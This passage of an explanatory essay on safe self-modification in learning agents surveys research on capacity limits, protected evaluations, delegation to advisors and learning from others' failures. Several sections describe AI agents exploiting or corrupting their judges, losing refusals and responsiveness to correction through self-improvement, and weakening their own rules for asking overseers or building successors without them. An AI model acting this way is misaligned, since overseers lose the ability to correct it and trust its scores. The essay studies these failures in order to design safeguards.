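Suppose the robot now modifies itself by adding 1 to d whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Lower-degree polynomials remain available, so the best fit never gets worse, and every step may look like progress. If the robot only switched to a faster way to find the coefficients, its capacity would stay the same.

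Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of the reachable family has a finite limit K. The reachable family contains every rule that the agent could come to use through the changes it would accept. If the limit exists, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best rule, with probability 1 − δ, grows roughly as

(K + log(1/δ)) / ε².

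If there is no limit, then no number of examples is enough for every possible source of data.

Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A family with a single rule has capacity 0, but an agent that can move freely between such families can reach every possible rule.

The theorem is about a worst-case guarantee, and an agent without that guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than such guarantees imply. An agent that is free to increase its capacity also won't necessarily do so forever. With 10 drafts, a robot whose only goal is fit gains nothing by going beyond degree 9. To prove that an agent will keep increasing its capacity, Wang and colleagues assume that it receives a bonus for capacity itself.

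Losing memory can also make a learnable task unlearnable. Suppose the robot must learn the whole number k at which loads become too heavy for it. The family of possible thresholds has a capacity of only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it from a modest number of examples. But a machine with N internal states can store at most N different answers, so it can't distinguish all values of k. Wang and colleagues prove that such a machine can't have the guarantee, however many examples it gets. A memory manager that permanently restricted the robot's memory could therefore damage its ability to learn without crashing it.

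### The Two-Gate rule

To preserve the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent adopt a new version only if it passes two gates. The first requires

(old version's error) − (new version's error) ≥ 2ε + τ,

where the agent measures both errors on validation data, examples that neither version used in training. The number ε limits how far a measured error can be from the true one, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The second gate requires the new version to belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

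Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. If the old version has a measured error of 20 per cent, the new version's must be 15 per cent or less for the agent to adopt it. The old version's true error is then at least 18 per cent and the new one's is at most 17 per cent, so the agent has improved by at least 1 point. Because every change adopted this way lowers the true error by at least 1 point, an agent that starts with a true error of 20 per cent can make at most 15 such changes if the best rule in the capped family has an error of 5 per cent.

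Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples. With K = 10 and 95 per cent confidence, reducing ε to 2 percentage points takes about 32,500 examples. Limiting the length of programs limits K, because the capacity of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. But for programs of up to one megabyte, that limit is about 8 million, and with K that large the same ε would take about 20 billion examples, which is impractical. Wang and colleagues leave finding practical measures of capacity as an open problem.

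The guarantee also assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source and that each version uses the rule in its family that best fits the training data. The designers must choose the cap and the margins before looking at the validation data. If they do, the agent can use the same validation data for many changes.

The agent must not be able to weaken the gates, since a change that removed them might look like an improvement. Designers could make the gates impossible to edit, enforce them from outside the agent, or allow only changes to them that preserve the same limit on capacity. Wang and colleagues admit that whatever protects the gates must also be protected, and don't claim to have solved this problem.

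The rule has a more basic weakness for fatal changes. It limits the average error, on the assumption that no single error counts for more than 1. A crash that ends the robot therefore counts no more than the worst ordinary mistake. A new version that corrects 60 mistakes in every 1,000 cases but adds one fatal crash lowers the average error by 5.9 percentage points and passes the first gate.

### Harm that appears after the test

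Suppose the new memory manager crashes the robot on one request in 10,000. A test needs about 23,000 requests to have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and a hundred copies could split those requests. But if the manager slowly leaks memory and crashes after a week, a hundred copies that run for two hours each will all pass.

Changes in an agent's memory can also have delayed effects. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, they simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and the ratings it had received. They ran it for 100 rounds and gave it 10 test questions after every tenth round to see how often it behaved unsafely.

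The agent's safety stayed stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. A copy of the agent would have passed a 50-round test, and it might also have passed a longer one if no simulated customer had asked for such a refund.

Some harmful code is designed to act only later. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn these into tools for their own use. They point out that such code can lie dormant during initial testing until a particular input triggers it. The most careful of the six language models refused only 7.28 per cent of the samples. When the researchers told it to assess the safety of each project first, it refused 69 per cent.

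### A test world unlike the real one

A tool that is harmless in a test may be dangerous the next time it is used. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents an innocent task, such as unpacking an archive, and let them write and save a tool while doing it. The next task was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive with a file name designed to point outside the chosen folder. Across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. Some tools were faulty from the start. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent left out a safety check when reusing it.

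Repeated testing in an inaccurate simulation can make this problem worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), describes PlayWorld, a system that lets a robot's controller practise inside a learned model that predicts what the robot would see. After prolonged practice, the controller's reward in the model can keep rising while its success on the real robot falls, because the controller adapts to small errors in the model's predictions. A robot that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 simulated copies would probably pick one that exploits such an error.

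Isolation adds to the mismatch, because a sandbox without a network protects the other machines in the warehouse but also hides what the change would do to them. The robot can copy its program but not its worn gripper or the memory chips near the furnace. Testers can imitate these, but only if they know that the wear and the heat matter.

### Damage to traits that nobody measured

An agent may get better at the task it is tested on and worse at something the test leaves out. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent draw lessons from its own work on SWE-bench for three rounds. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before the three rounds and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The language model was the same, and only the lessons in its memory were new.

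In another system, a program optimised the sequence of steps that an agent follows. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although none of the new steps looked dangerous. The agent now wrote three answers and picked one, and it tended to prefer the most detailed even when that was the most harmful.

A tester can find this kind of damage by measuring the missing trait, but only if they think to measure it. Repairing the damage is harder. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9 per cent of harmful requests, still far below the original rate.

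The ability to learn from correction is especially important for an agent that will keep changing. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent can lose this ability while remaining competent. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight. It may do its task better than ever, so each step would pass a performance test. They propose testing how strongly an agent responds to a batch of corrections. A tester could correct a few mistakes made by the warehouse robot's copy, then check whether the copy avoids similar mistakes in cases the corrections didn't mention.

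### When the change corrupts the judge

The agent that deleted its markers interfered with the evidence for its own score, but an evaluation can also go wrong without interference if an agent saves a bad test and keeps using it. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot system called SEAR. In one run, the system saved a program for recognising successful attempts. The program later approved 699 attempts, 91 per cent of which had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

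This kind of error reinforces itself. When the judge marks a failed grasp as a success, the robot trains on it and produces more failed grasps of the same kind. In another simulation in the review, changes passed their tests through 123 rounds, yet the robot never completed its target task, partly because the system had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

Luo and colleagues recommend a protected evaluation, a source of judgments that the new version can't rewrite. The evaluation could use separate physical trials, sensor readings that the agent can't edit, or human inspectors. One of the systems they review, ENPIRE, already checks results through services that its coding agents can't modify. An outside device could check whether the copy with the new memory manager still responds, so that the test doesn't rely on the copy's own reports.

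A protected judge can still be too lenient or too strict. In one study in the review, a program repeatedly revised the software that controls a robot. When the system accepted every revision, performance fell within a few rounds, but when each revision had to beat the current version, success on simulated tasks rose from 51 to 67 per cent. In a separate, artificial experiment, a very cautious judge accepted no updates, and the robot learned better when it adopted every update. The second result gives little support for leniency where a single bad update could be fatal.

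### What a rollback cannot restore

If a change passes its tests and still causes trouble, the outside device can reinstall the old version. This can fail because the parts of a program depend on each other. The new memory manager may have rearranged the robot's stored data in a way that the old one can't read, so reinstalling only the old manager could cause a crash. Luo and colleagues therefore advise restoring a complete set of versions that work together.

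They also stress that a rollback "restores only computational state". It can't repair a damaged gripper or a crushed object. Limits on what a new version may do, and a way to stop it, must therefore be in place before its first physical trial. The robot could begin with empty boxes and slow movements in an area without people, because restoring its saved program wouldn't help a worker if it crashed while holding a full crate above them.

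## Handing the dangerous decision to an advisor

Reinstalling the old program can't undo physical damage, so the warehouse robot needs to know whether a memory manager is safe before installing it. An engineer who has looked after such robots for years without ruining one might know, but may be unable to write that knowledge as axioms for a proof or as a list of forbidden edits. Kosoy observes that human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, and suggests that a program could acquire it by working alongside a person.

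The engineer would then be the robot's advisor, another agent that the robot trusts not to enter traps and can hand decisions to. The difficulty is knowing when to hand one over. A robot that never does so has to guess which action is fatal, as in Kosoy's two worlds, but it will never become better than its advisor if it hands over every decision.

### Delegation step by step

In each round of delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts directly or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which affects the world as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees both the action and the result.

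The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally probable. Each one describes how the world responds to every action and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each situation. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it consults every hypothesis still on its list. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking that action in the present situation, the agent takes it. If even one gives the advisor no chance of taking it, the agent delegates.
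3. It updates the probabilities from what it observes, including the advisor's action if it delegated.
4. It removes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it has removed the hypothesis it was following, it spends the remaining rounds taking any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action does.

The check depends on what the advisor is like. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every situation, it never takes an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε. If v(a | s) is the probability that the advisor takes action a in situation s, the conditions are

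v(a | s) = 0 for every action a that leads into a trap, and

v(a* | s) > ε for at least one optimal action a*.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list and gives the advisor some chance of taking an action, that action can't lead into a trap, because the advisor never enters one. The agent can therefore safely take it.

The advisor can otherwise be mediocre. If every action is safe, even an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to it would do badly. Kosoy's agent can do much better because it learns which of the safe actions yields the most reward.

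### One engineer and two drafts

Suppose the robot has a working memory manager and two drafts, a and b. Each night it can keep the old manager, install a draft or leave the decision to the engineer. It starts with three equally probable hypotheses.

| What is true of the drafts | What the engineer does when asked |
|---|---|
| Draft a is an improvement and draft b is fatal | Installs a with probability 0.3, otherwise keeps the old manager |
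| Draft b is an improvement and draft a is fatal | Installs b with probability 0.3, otherwise keeps the old manager |
| Both drafts are fatal | Always keeps the old manager |

If the robot picks the hypothesis that favours draft a, it plans to install draft a. The engineer would never install draft a under the other two hypotheses, so the robot delegates the decision to the engineer. If the engineer installs draft a, only the first hypothesis remains, and the robot could safely reinstall it by itself after a repair.

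If the engineer keeps the old manager, the robot learns less. Each refusal multiplies by 0.7 the odds of each hopeful hypothesis against the hypothesis that both drafts are fatal. With η = 0.01, the robot drops both hopeful hypotheses after 13 refusals and keeps the old manager without asking again. If draft a is an improvement, the engineer will still refuse 13 times in a row with probability 0.7^13, or about 1 per cent, so the robot will occasionally give up a good draft.

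In this example, if the robot drops the true hypothesis, it misses only an improvement. In another case, it might drop the only hypothesis that predicted a trap. Kosoy proves that the probability of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most η × (N − 1), which is 2 per cent here. Delegation therefore leaves a small risk of a fatal change, which the designer can reduce by lowering η.

### How often the agent has to ask

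Lowering η makes the agent ask more often. Each delegation provides some information, because the advisor either takes the doubtful action, which eliminates the hypotheses that excluded it, or does something else, which counts against the hypotheses that made it likely. The agent begins with a limited amount of uncertainty, ln N, so it can't keep learning from delegations forever. Kosoy shows that the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to

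ln N / (η × ε).

The designer has to set η and the number of rounds per hypothesis in advance, to suit the discount factor γ. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, is at most

C × [N^6 × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. An agent with γ = 0.9999 looks ahead about 10,000 steps, and the last factor is then 0.1. For an agent that looks ahead 10,000 times further, it is 0.01. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so the second agent needs only about ten times as many.

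Total regret therefore grows more slowly than the horizon even though the world contains traps. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the factor N^6 makes the bound weak when there are many hypotheses.

### Deferring when there is something to learn

After proving their "Try Everything" lemma, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which doesn't need a finite list. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to the policies its mentor might be following. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it lets the mentor act instead, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

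The expected information gain measures how far the agent expects an observation to shift its probabilities. Suppose watching the engineer once would settle whether they restart the robot before an installation. If the robot considers both answers equally likely, it expects to gain 1 bit. If it is already 99 per cent sure of one answer, it expects to gain only about 0.08 bits and has little reason to watch.

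Some lessons take more than one step, so Mentee considers handovers of every length m. Let G(m, k) be the information it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. Its probability of deferring now is the sum, over all m and all k below m, of

1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, c × G(m, k)/m),

where the designer chooses c. A higher c makes the agent defer more.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to 0, provided the agent's effective planning horizon stays bounded. If it didn't, the agent would gain infinite information, but its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. If V_M(h) and V_H(h) are the values of following Mentee's policy and the mentor's policy after a history h, then with probability 1

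lim inf [V_M(h) − V_H(h)] ≥ 0.

They tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers elsewhere on the grid gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only 6.7 per cent of its steps.

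The guarantee is weaker than the experiment might suggest. Like asymptotic optimality, it holds even for an agent that has already crashed for good. The mentor makes exploration safe, but nothing checks the actions Mentee chooses for their expected reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could generalise poorly and destroy itself with one of these actions. Kosoy's agent checks every action, including those it chooses for their expected reward.

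### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the goal. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is then the probability of surviving to the end, and the agent's regret is

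(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent never sees these payoffs. It knows only what the mentor has told it.

Sublinear regret would be too weak a standard because small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut and his co-authors therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the advisor to approach 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows.

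They assume "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Reusing the action for the similar input can lower the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. Their first result is that, despite this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

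The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and uses a coin toss to decide which of two actions is safe in each, so a question about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

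The mentor in this proof follows a policy with thousands of unrelated exceptions. The agent can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of limited capacity. This works if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in one region, or if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an opponent to choose the inputs. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses the weights to propose an action, but asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the loss from each one. If n numbers describe an input, regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from constant and logarithmic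 factors.

This model evaluates the mentor on the same inputs the agent meets, so it doesn't count what the agent loses by steering itself into a worse situation. In their later work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the agent start from the same state and live separate lives. The agent's regret then includes everything it loses by entering a trap. They give an algorithm for which both the regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly as

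T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The guarantee covers infinitely many states and doesn't require resets. However, this agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor.

The number of questions allowed also rises steeply with n. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound allows questions in about 3 per cent of rounds if one number describes the state and about 53 per cent if ten do. Describing the robot's program would take far more than ten numbers.

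The algorithm must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description would represent the spots as dissimilar. Describing programs this well would already require knowing a great deal about which edits are fatal.

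### Advice on a change nobody has made

The engineer in the example knew which draft was safe. But with a new kind of memory manager that nobody has run, the engineer may know no more than the robot. If the old manager has also stopped working, the engineer has to guess between the drafts, just as the robot would.

If the old manager still works, the engineer can avoid every trap by refusing every draft. But if one of the drafts is an improvement, an engineer who always refuses isn't ε-sane, because they never take the best action. The robot will learn to refuse too. An engineer who installs the good draft once in 1,000 requests is ε-sane for a small enough ε, but Kosoy's bound then allows about 100 times as many delegations as it does for an engineer who installs it once in 10 requests.

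An advisor can therefore help with a new change only by using another source of knowledge. The engineer might read the code, run the draft on a spare robot beside the furnace, or remember how a similar program failed elsewhere. The robot could do some of this itself with the same access, but the engineer can do it without relying on the robot's memory.

The advisor could also be a program that inspects drafts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe mislabels at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself, then makes an unsafe request if the answer is "safe" and a safe request if the answer is "unsafe".

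The paper concludes that checking only a small class of agents doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must then decide which agents belong to the class. This is too pessimistic for the robot's purpose. A checker that approves a draft only when it has a correct proof of safety would label the contrary agent unsafe, wrongly rejecting a harmless agent. The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but it allows one whose only mistakes are rejecting safe drafts, provided the axioms are correct.

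### Dangers the advisor avoids by habit

An advisor can avoid a danger without knowing it exists. Suppose the engineer always installs new software while the robot is on its charging dock, because the cable is there. Nobody has noticed that installing on battery power sometimes corrupts the robot's memory. If the robot asks whether it may install a draft on battery power in aisle nine, the engineer will see no reason to object.

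Cohen and colleagues expect this to be common in complex environments, where a mentor may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar. A mentor who only watches and vetoes dangerous actions would give no protection against such a danger. Delegation can protect against it, because the agent learns from what the advisor does without needing the advisor to explain why. Kosoy's robot would refuse to install the draft in aisle nine as long as one credible hypothesis implied that the engineer never installs anything there. But if the robot's description of the situation left out whether the robot was on the dock, it would treat every installation alike and lose this protection. Mentee could lose the protection too, since it might expect a profitable installation to work anywhere.

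Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that treats novelty itself as a reason to hand over control. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, the value it expects is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p.

A mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or less. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough for the mentor to take over. An agent used to high rewards has little to gain from something new and a lot to lose. Its prior includes worlds in which the first occurrence of any simple event leads to −L forever, and past experience can't rule them out.

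Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. A short program can recognise "an installation away from the dock", so a large enough L would prevent the robot from being the first to try one, even though nobody knows about the danger. The mentor only has to know a safe alternative.

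However, the agent can't distinguish a dangerous novelty from a useful one, so it would also refuse to be the first to install a much better memory manager. The authors accept that some achievements beyond the mentors' abilities will be out of its reach. The agent is also uncomputable. Finally, the engineer's habits protect the robot only in situations the engineer would normally get into. If the robot drives to aisle nine with a failing memory manager and then hands over control, the engineer has to deal with a situation that their habits have always kept them out of.

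### Changes that affect when the agent asks

All these theorems assume that the rule for asking stays the same while the agent learns. A self-modifying agent may change that rule, perhaps without noticing. Kosoy's agent stores the probabilities of its hypotheses in memory. If a faulty memory manager overwrites one of these probabilities with 0, no later evidence can raise it, and the robot may lose the only hypothesis that predicted harm from an action. It will then take that action without asking.

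The robot might also weaken the rule on purpose, because asking takes time. If it raised η from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example with two drafts, it would stop asking after 6 refusals instead of 13. The change would look like an improvement in every test that counted interruptions, but the bound on the probability of dropping the true hypothesis would rise from 2 to 20 per cent.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent might build a successor that lacks the rule. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. This could happen even if the original never altered its own code, so a ban on editing the asking routine would not be enough.

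For direct changes, the designer could require the robot to let the advisor decide on every edit to the routine, its stored probabilities and the programs they depend on, including the memory manager. The designer could also keep the routine and its data on a separate device that the robot can't edit. Accidental damage is harder to guard against because it can remove the robot's reason to consult the advisor, and the robot then won't ask about the damage. An engineer who inspected the robot every Friday, even when it hadn't asked, could find the damage if the robot was still running by then.

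## One agent alone and many agents that see each other fail

An engineer who knows which memory managers are dangerous probably learned some of this from robots that crashed. If the warehouse robot received reports of those crashes, it could learn from them without the engineer. Psychologists call this vicarious learning. It lets an agent learn from trials that were fatal to other agents, provided that it finds out about the failures and believes they apply to itself.

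### Seeing oneself as one mind among many

In Bensinger's dialogue, Rob can learn from other people's deaths and injuries because he thinks of himself as "one mind among many". He uses what he knows about how his own brain and experiences are related to work out what a drug or an injury does to other people's minds. He then applies what he has learned about them to himself. Both steps require him to believe that he is like them.

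Xia objects that human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict what happens to them as well as Rob can. Rob agrees, but says AIXI has no reason to count itself among them. AIXI is not on its own list of possible programs, so even two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and neither could directly apply what happens to the other to itself.

One reader of the dialogue wondered whether it would help to train two such agents by letting them watch themselves in mirrors, with a smiley face that lights up at every reward, and then putting them in a room together. Another reader replied that when one agent is destroyed, the other's observations continue, so the survivor never observes what it is like for observations to end.

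The first reader then suggested connecting several AIXItls so that each could read the others' observations and rewards. The simplest explanation of all these records, including the agent's own, might be that the same kind of machine produces them all. If an anvil then landed on one machine and its record turned to garbage, the others could predict that an anvil would do the same to them. This seems a good answer to the objection about the twins, because the twin's destruction would appear as a change in the kind of record AIXItl already predicts. But AIXItl would still have to find a short program that approximates machines as complicated as itself.

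An agent doesn't have to be certain that it resembles the others. Suppose the robot puts the risk of a new memory manager at 5 per cent and then learns that all 900 machines that installed it crashed. If it gives a probability s to being like them, its new estimate is about

s × 0.999 + (1 − s) × 0.05.

With s = 0.05, the estimate is 9.7 per cent, which is already too high for a 10 per cent improvement. Reports of safe installations justify installing the manager only when s is much higher. A robot that starts with an estimate of 50 per cent and learns of 900 safe installations must be about 82 per cent sure that it is like the other machines. An agent that sets s to 0, as Rob thinks AIXI in effect does, learns nothing from either set of reports.

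### What a lone survivor can infer

A lone agent's record looks the same whether its changes were safe or it was lucky. Humanity has a similar problem when it estimates its own risk of extinction, because it has the history of only one planet. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this history makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are, because people can't find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing.

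Suppose a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. If people are still alive afterwards, the probability that there was an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The real probability of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches 0, so Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. By the same argument, the robot could learn nothing about the risk of fatal changes from its clean logs.

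Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth, while Jack could not. But both know the same facts about Earth's history, and Jack's knowledge that he is Jack and not Jill is not evidence about volcanoes. If Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that the risk is low, so can Jack.

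A small example shows what happens to the factor of 5.5. Suppose Jack knows that Q is 0.1 and finds that Earth has had one eruption, which wasn't fatal, in 11 periods. The probability of exactly this history is

P × 0.1 × (1 − P)^10,

which is about 0.0035 if P is 1/11 and about 0.00005 if P is 1/2. The history therefore favours 1/11 over 1/2 by a factor of about 72. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect this comparison, because the 0.1 appears in both results.

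Someone who already knew that P was 1/2 should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find this should believe that P is 1/2. If P were 1/2, life would have only a 0.14 per cent chance of surviving 11 periods, compared with 39 per cent if P were 1/11. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues leave out the evidence that survival itself provides.

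Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, but his reply seems right. It also fits the earlier finding that a robot should become more confident with each restart it survives. Jack can watch only his own planet, so Jill would have better evidence than he does if she could watch a thousand planets like Earth and count how many had died.

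People can look beyond Earth for some of this evidence. Ćirković and colleagues point out that the Moon should preserve a better record of impacts than Earth, because its surface erodes far more slowly. But scientists could not yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the large craters came from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago. They also consider knowledge of nearby stars a better guide than Earth's past to the risk of a passing star throwing Earth out of its orbit.

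### How many agents it takes

Suppose a new memory manager has a 5 per cent chance of killing each robot that installs it, independently of the others. A lone robot that installs it will probably survive and learn very little. If the robot first thought the manager was equally likely to be harmless or to carry this risk, surviving would lower its estimate of the probability that the manager is dangerous only from 50 to 48.7 per cent.

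If 60 robots install the manager, the probability that at least one dies is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954.

The danger will therefore almost certainly come to light, and on average 57 robots will survive to learn of it.

It takes more robots to show that a change is safe. If the manager killed 1 per cent of robots, the probability that 300 robots would all survive would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So if all 300 survive, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if n robots all survive, the risk is below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

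The number of survivals the robot should wait for depends on how large the improvement is. For a 10 per cent improvement, the highest acceptable risk is about 9 per cent, and 32 survivals are enough to put the risk below that. A 1 per cent improvement requires about 300. If a crash could also injure someone, the acceptable risk for the 10 per cent improvement might fall to 0.9 per cent, and the robot should then wait for about 330.

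A breakdown alone doesn't show whether a robot's new manager caused it. Suppose 1 per cent of robots break down in any week for reasons unrelated to the manager. Among 60 robots that changed nothing, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will break down that week. The fleet therefore needs a comparison group that keeps the old manager, or it may reject a good new manager because of a worn-out battery.

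Installing one at a time also limits the losses. If 60 robots all install a manager with a 5 per cent risk at once, three will die on average. If they install it one at a time and stop at the first death, they will lose only one, usually within the first 20 or so. This takes much longer, especially if each robot has to run for a week before the next one starts.

### Monkeys that learn fear from other monkeys

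Animals can learn about danger from others even when none of them dies. In a 1984 experiment described in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, Susan Mineka and her collaborators let six monkeys that weren't afraid of snakes watch their parents act afraid near snakes. Five of the six became afraid too.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used 22 laboratory-raised monkeys to test whether monkeys could learn to fear anything in this way. Each monkey had to reach over an object in an open box to get food, which a frightened monkey would refuse to do. The experimenters then showed the monkeys videotapes of another monkey refusing in terror, edited so that the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to a toy snake on some tapes and to silk flowers on others.

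After 12 sessions, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes were afraid of toy snakes, but those that had watched the flower tapes weren't afraid of flowers. A second experiment gave the same result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. The monkeys could learn about flowers, because in an earlier experiment they had learned to use them as a signal for food about as well as they used toy snakes.

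One of the two monkeys on the tapes had also grown up in the laboratory and had learned its fear by watching. A warning can therefore pass from one monkey to another without a snake biting either of them. This is much safer than learning from deaths, but a false alarm could spread in the same way.

The flower tapes show that an observer's existing biases can limit what it learns from others. If a new kind of flower were deadly, these monkeys might ignore the terror of a monkey that had narrowly escaped it. A robot with a similar bias might read many reports of crashes caused by the logging routine and still treat only memory managers as dangerous.

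### Moose whose predators came back

By the late twentieth century, some moose in Scandinavia and around Yellowstone had lived for 50 to 130 years without dangerous predators. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) report that when the predators returned, bears in Scandinavia killed inexperienced adult moose at disproportionately high rates. The science writer Kate Wong describes tests in which researchers exposed moose to the sounds and smells of predators. Alaskan moose, which had always lived with predators, often stopped feeding or took up a defensive posture. Moose from areas without predators were six times less likely than Alaskan moose to recognise the predators.

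Some of the inexperienced moose learned quickly. According to Newswise's *Yellowstone moose have lost some spring in their step*, mothers in the Jackson Hole area whose calves had been killed became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Joel Berger, one of the researchers, thought moose that had lost even one calf might become as wary as Alaskan moose within a single generation. The birds in the earlier example took 87 generations to spread an inherited fear.

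In these cases, the calf suffered the fatal failure and its mother learned from it. But the wolves chose which calves to kill, so the mothers that lost calves may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they reacted to wolf calls. The result also doesn't show that moose learn from the deaths of strangers. A robot might likewise receive detailed information about a crash in its own warehouse but only a database entry about a crash elsewhere.

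### Organisations that launch rockets

An organisation that launches rockets usually survives a failed launch, though the rocket rarely does. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how orbital launch organisations' earlier successes and failures affected the chance that a later launch would fail. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and they retained what they learned from failures for longer. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

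A success can hide a fault that nearly caused a disaster. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying shuttles. In January 2003, foam broke off again during the launch of Columbia and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for more than two years while it investigated and made changes.

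Madsen and Desai used records rather than an experiment, so they had to separate learning from other changes in the industry statistically. Their finding about successes is consistent with the arithmetic above. Three hundred successful installations are good evidence that a memory manager is safe, but they don't help an engineer find out why it fails in the 301st.

### When failures disappear from the record

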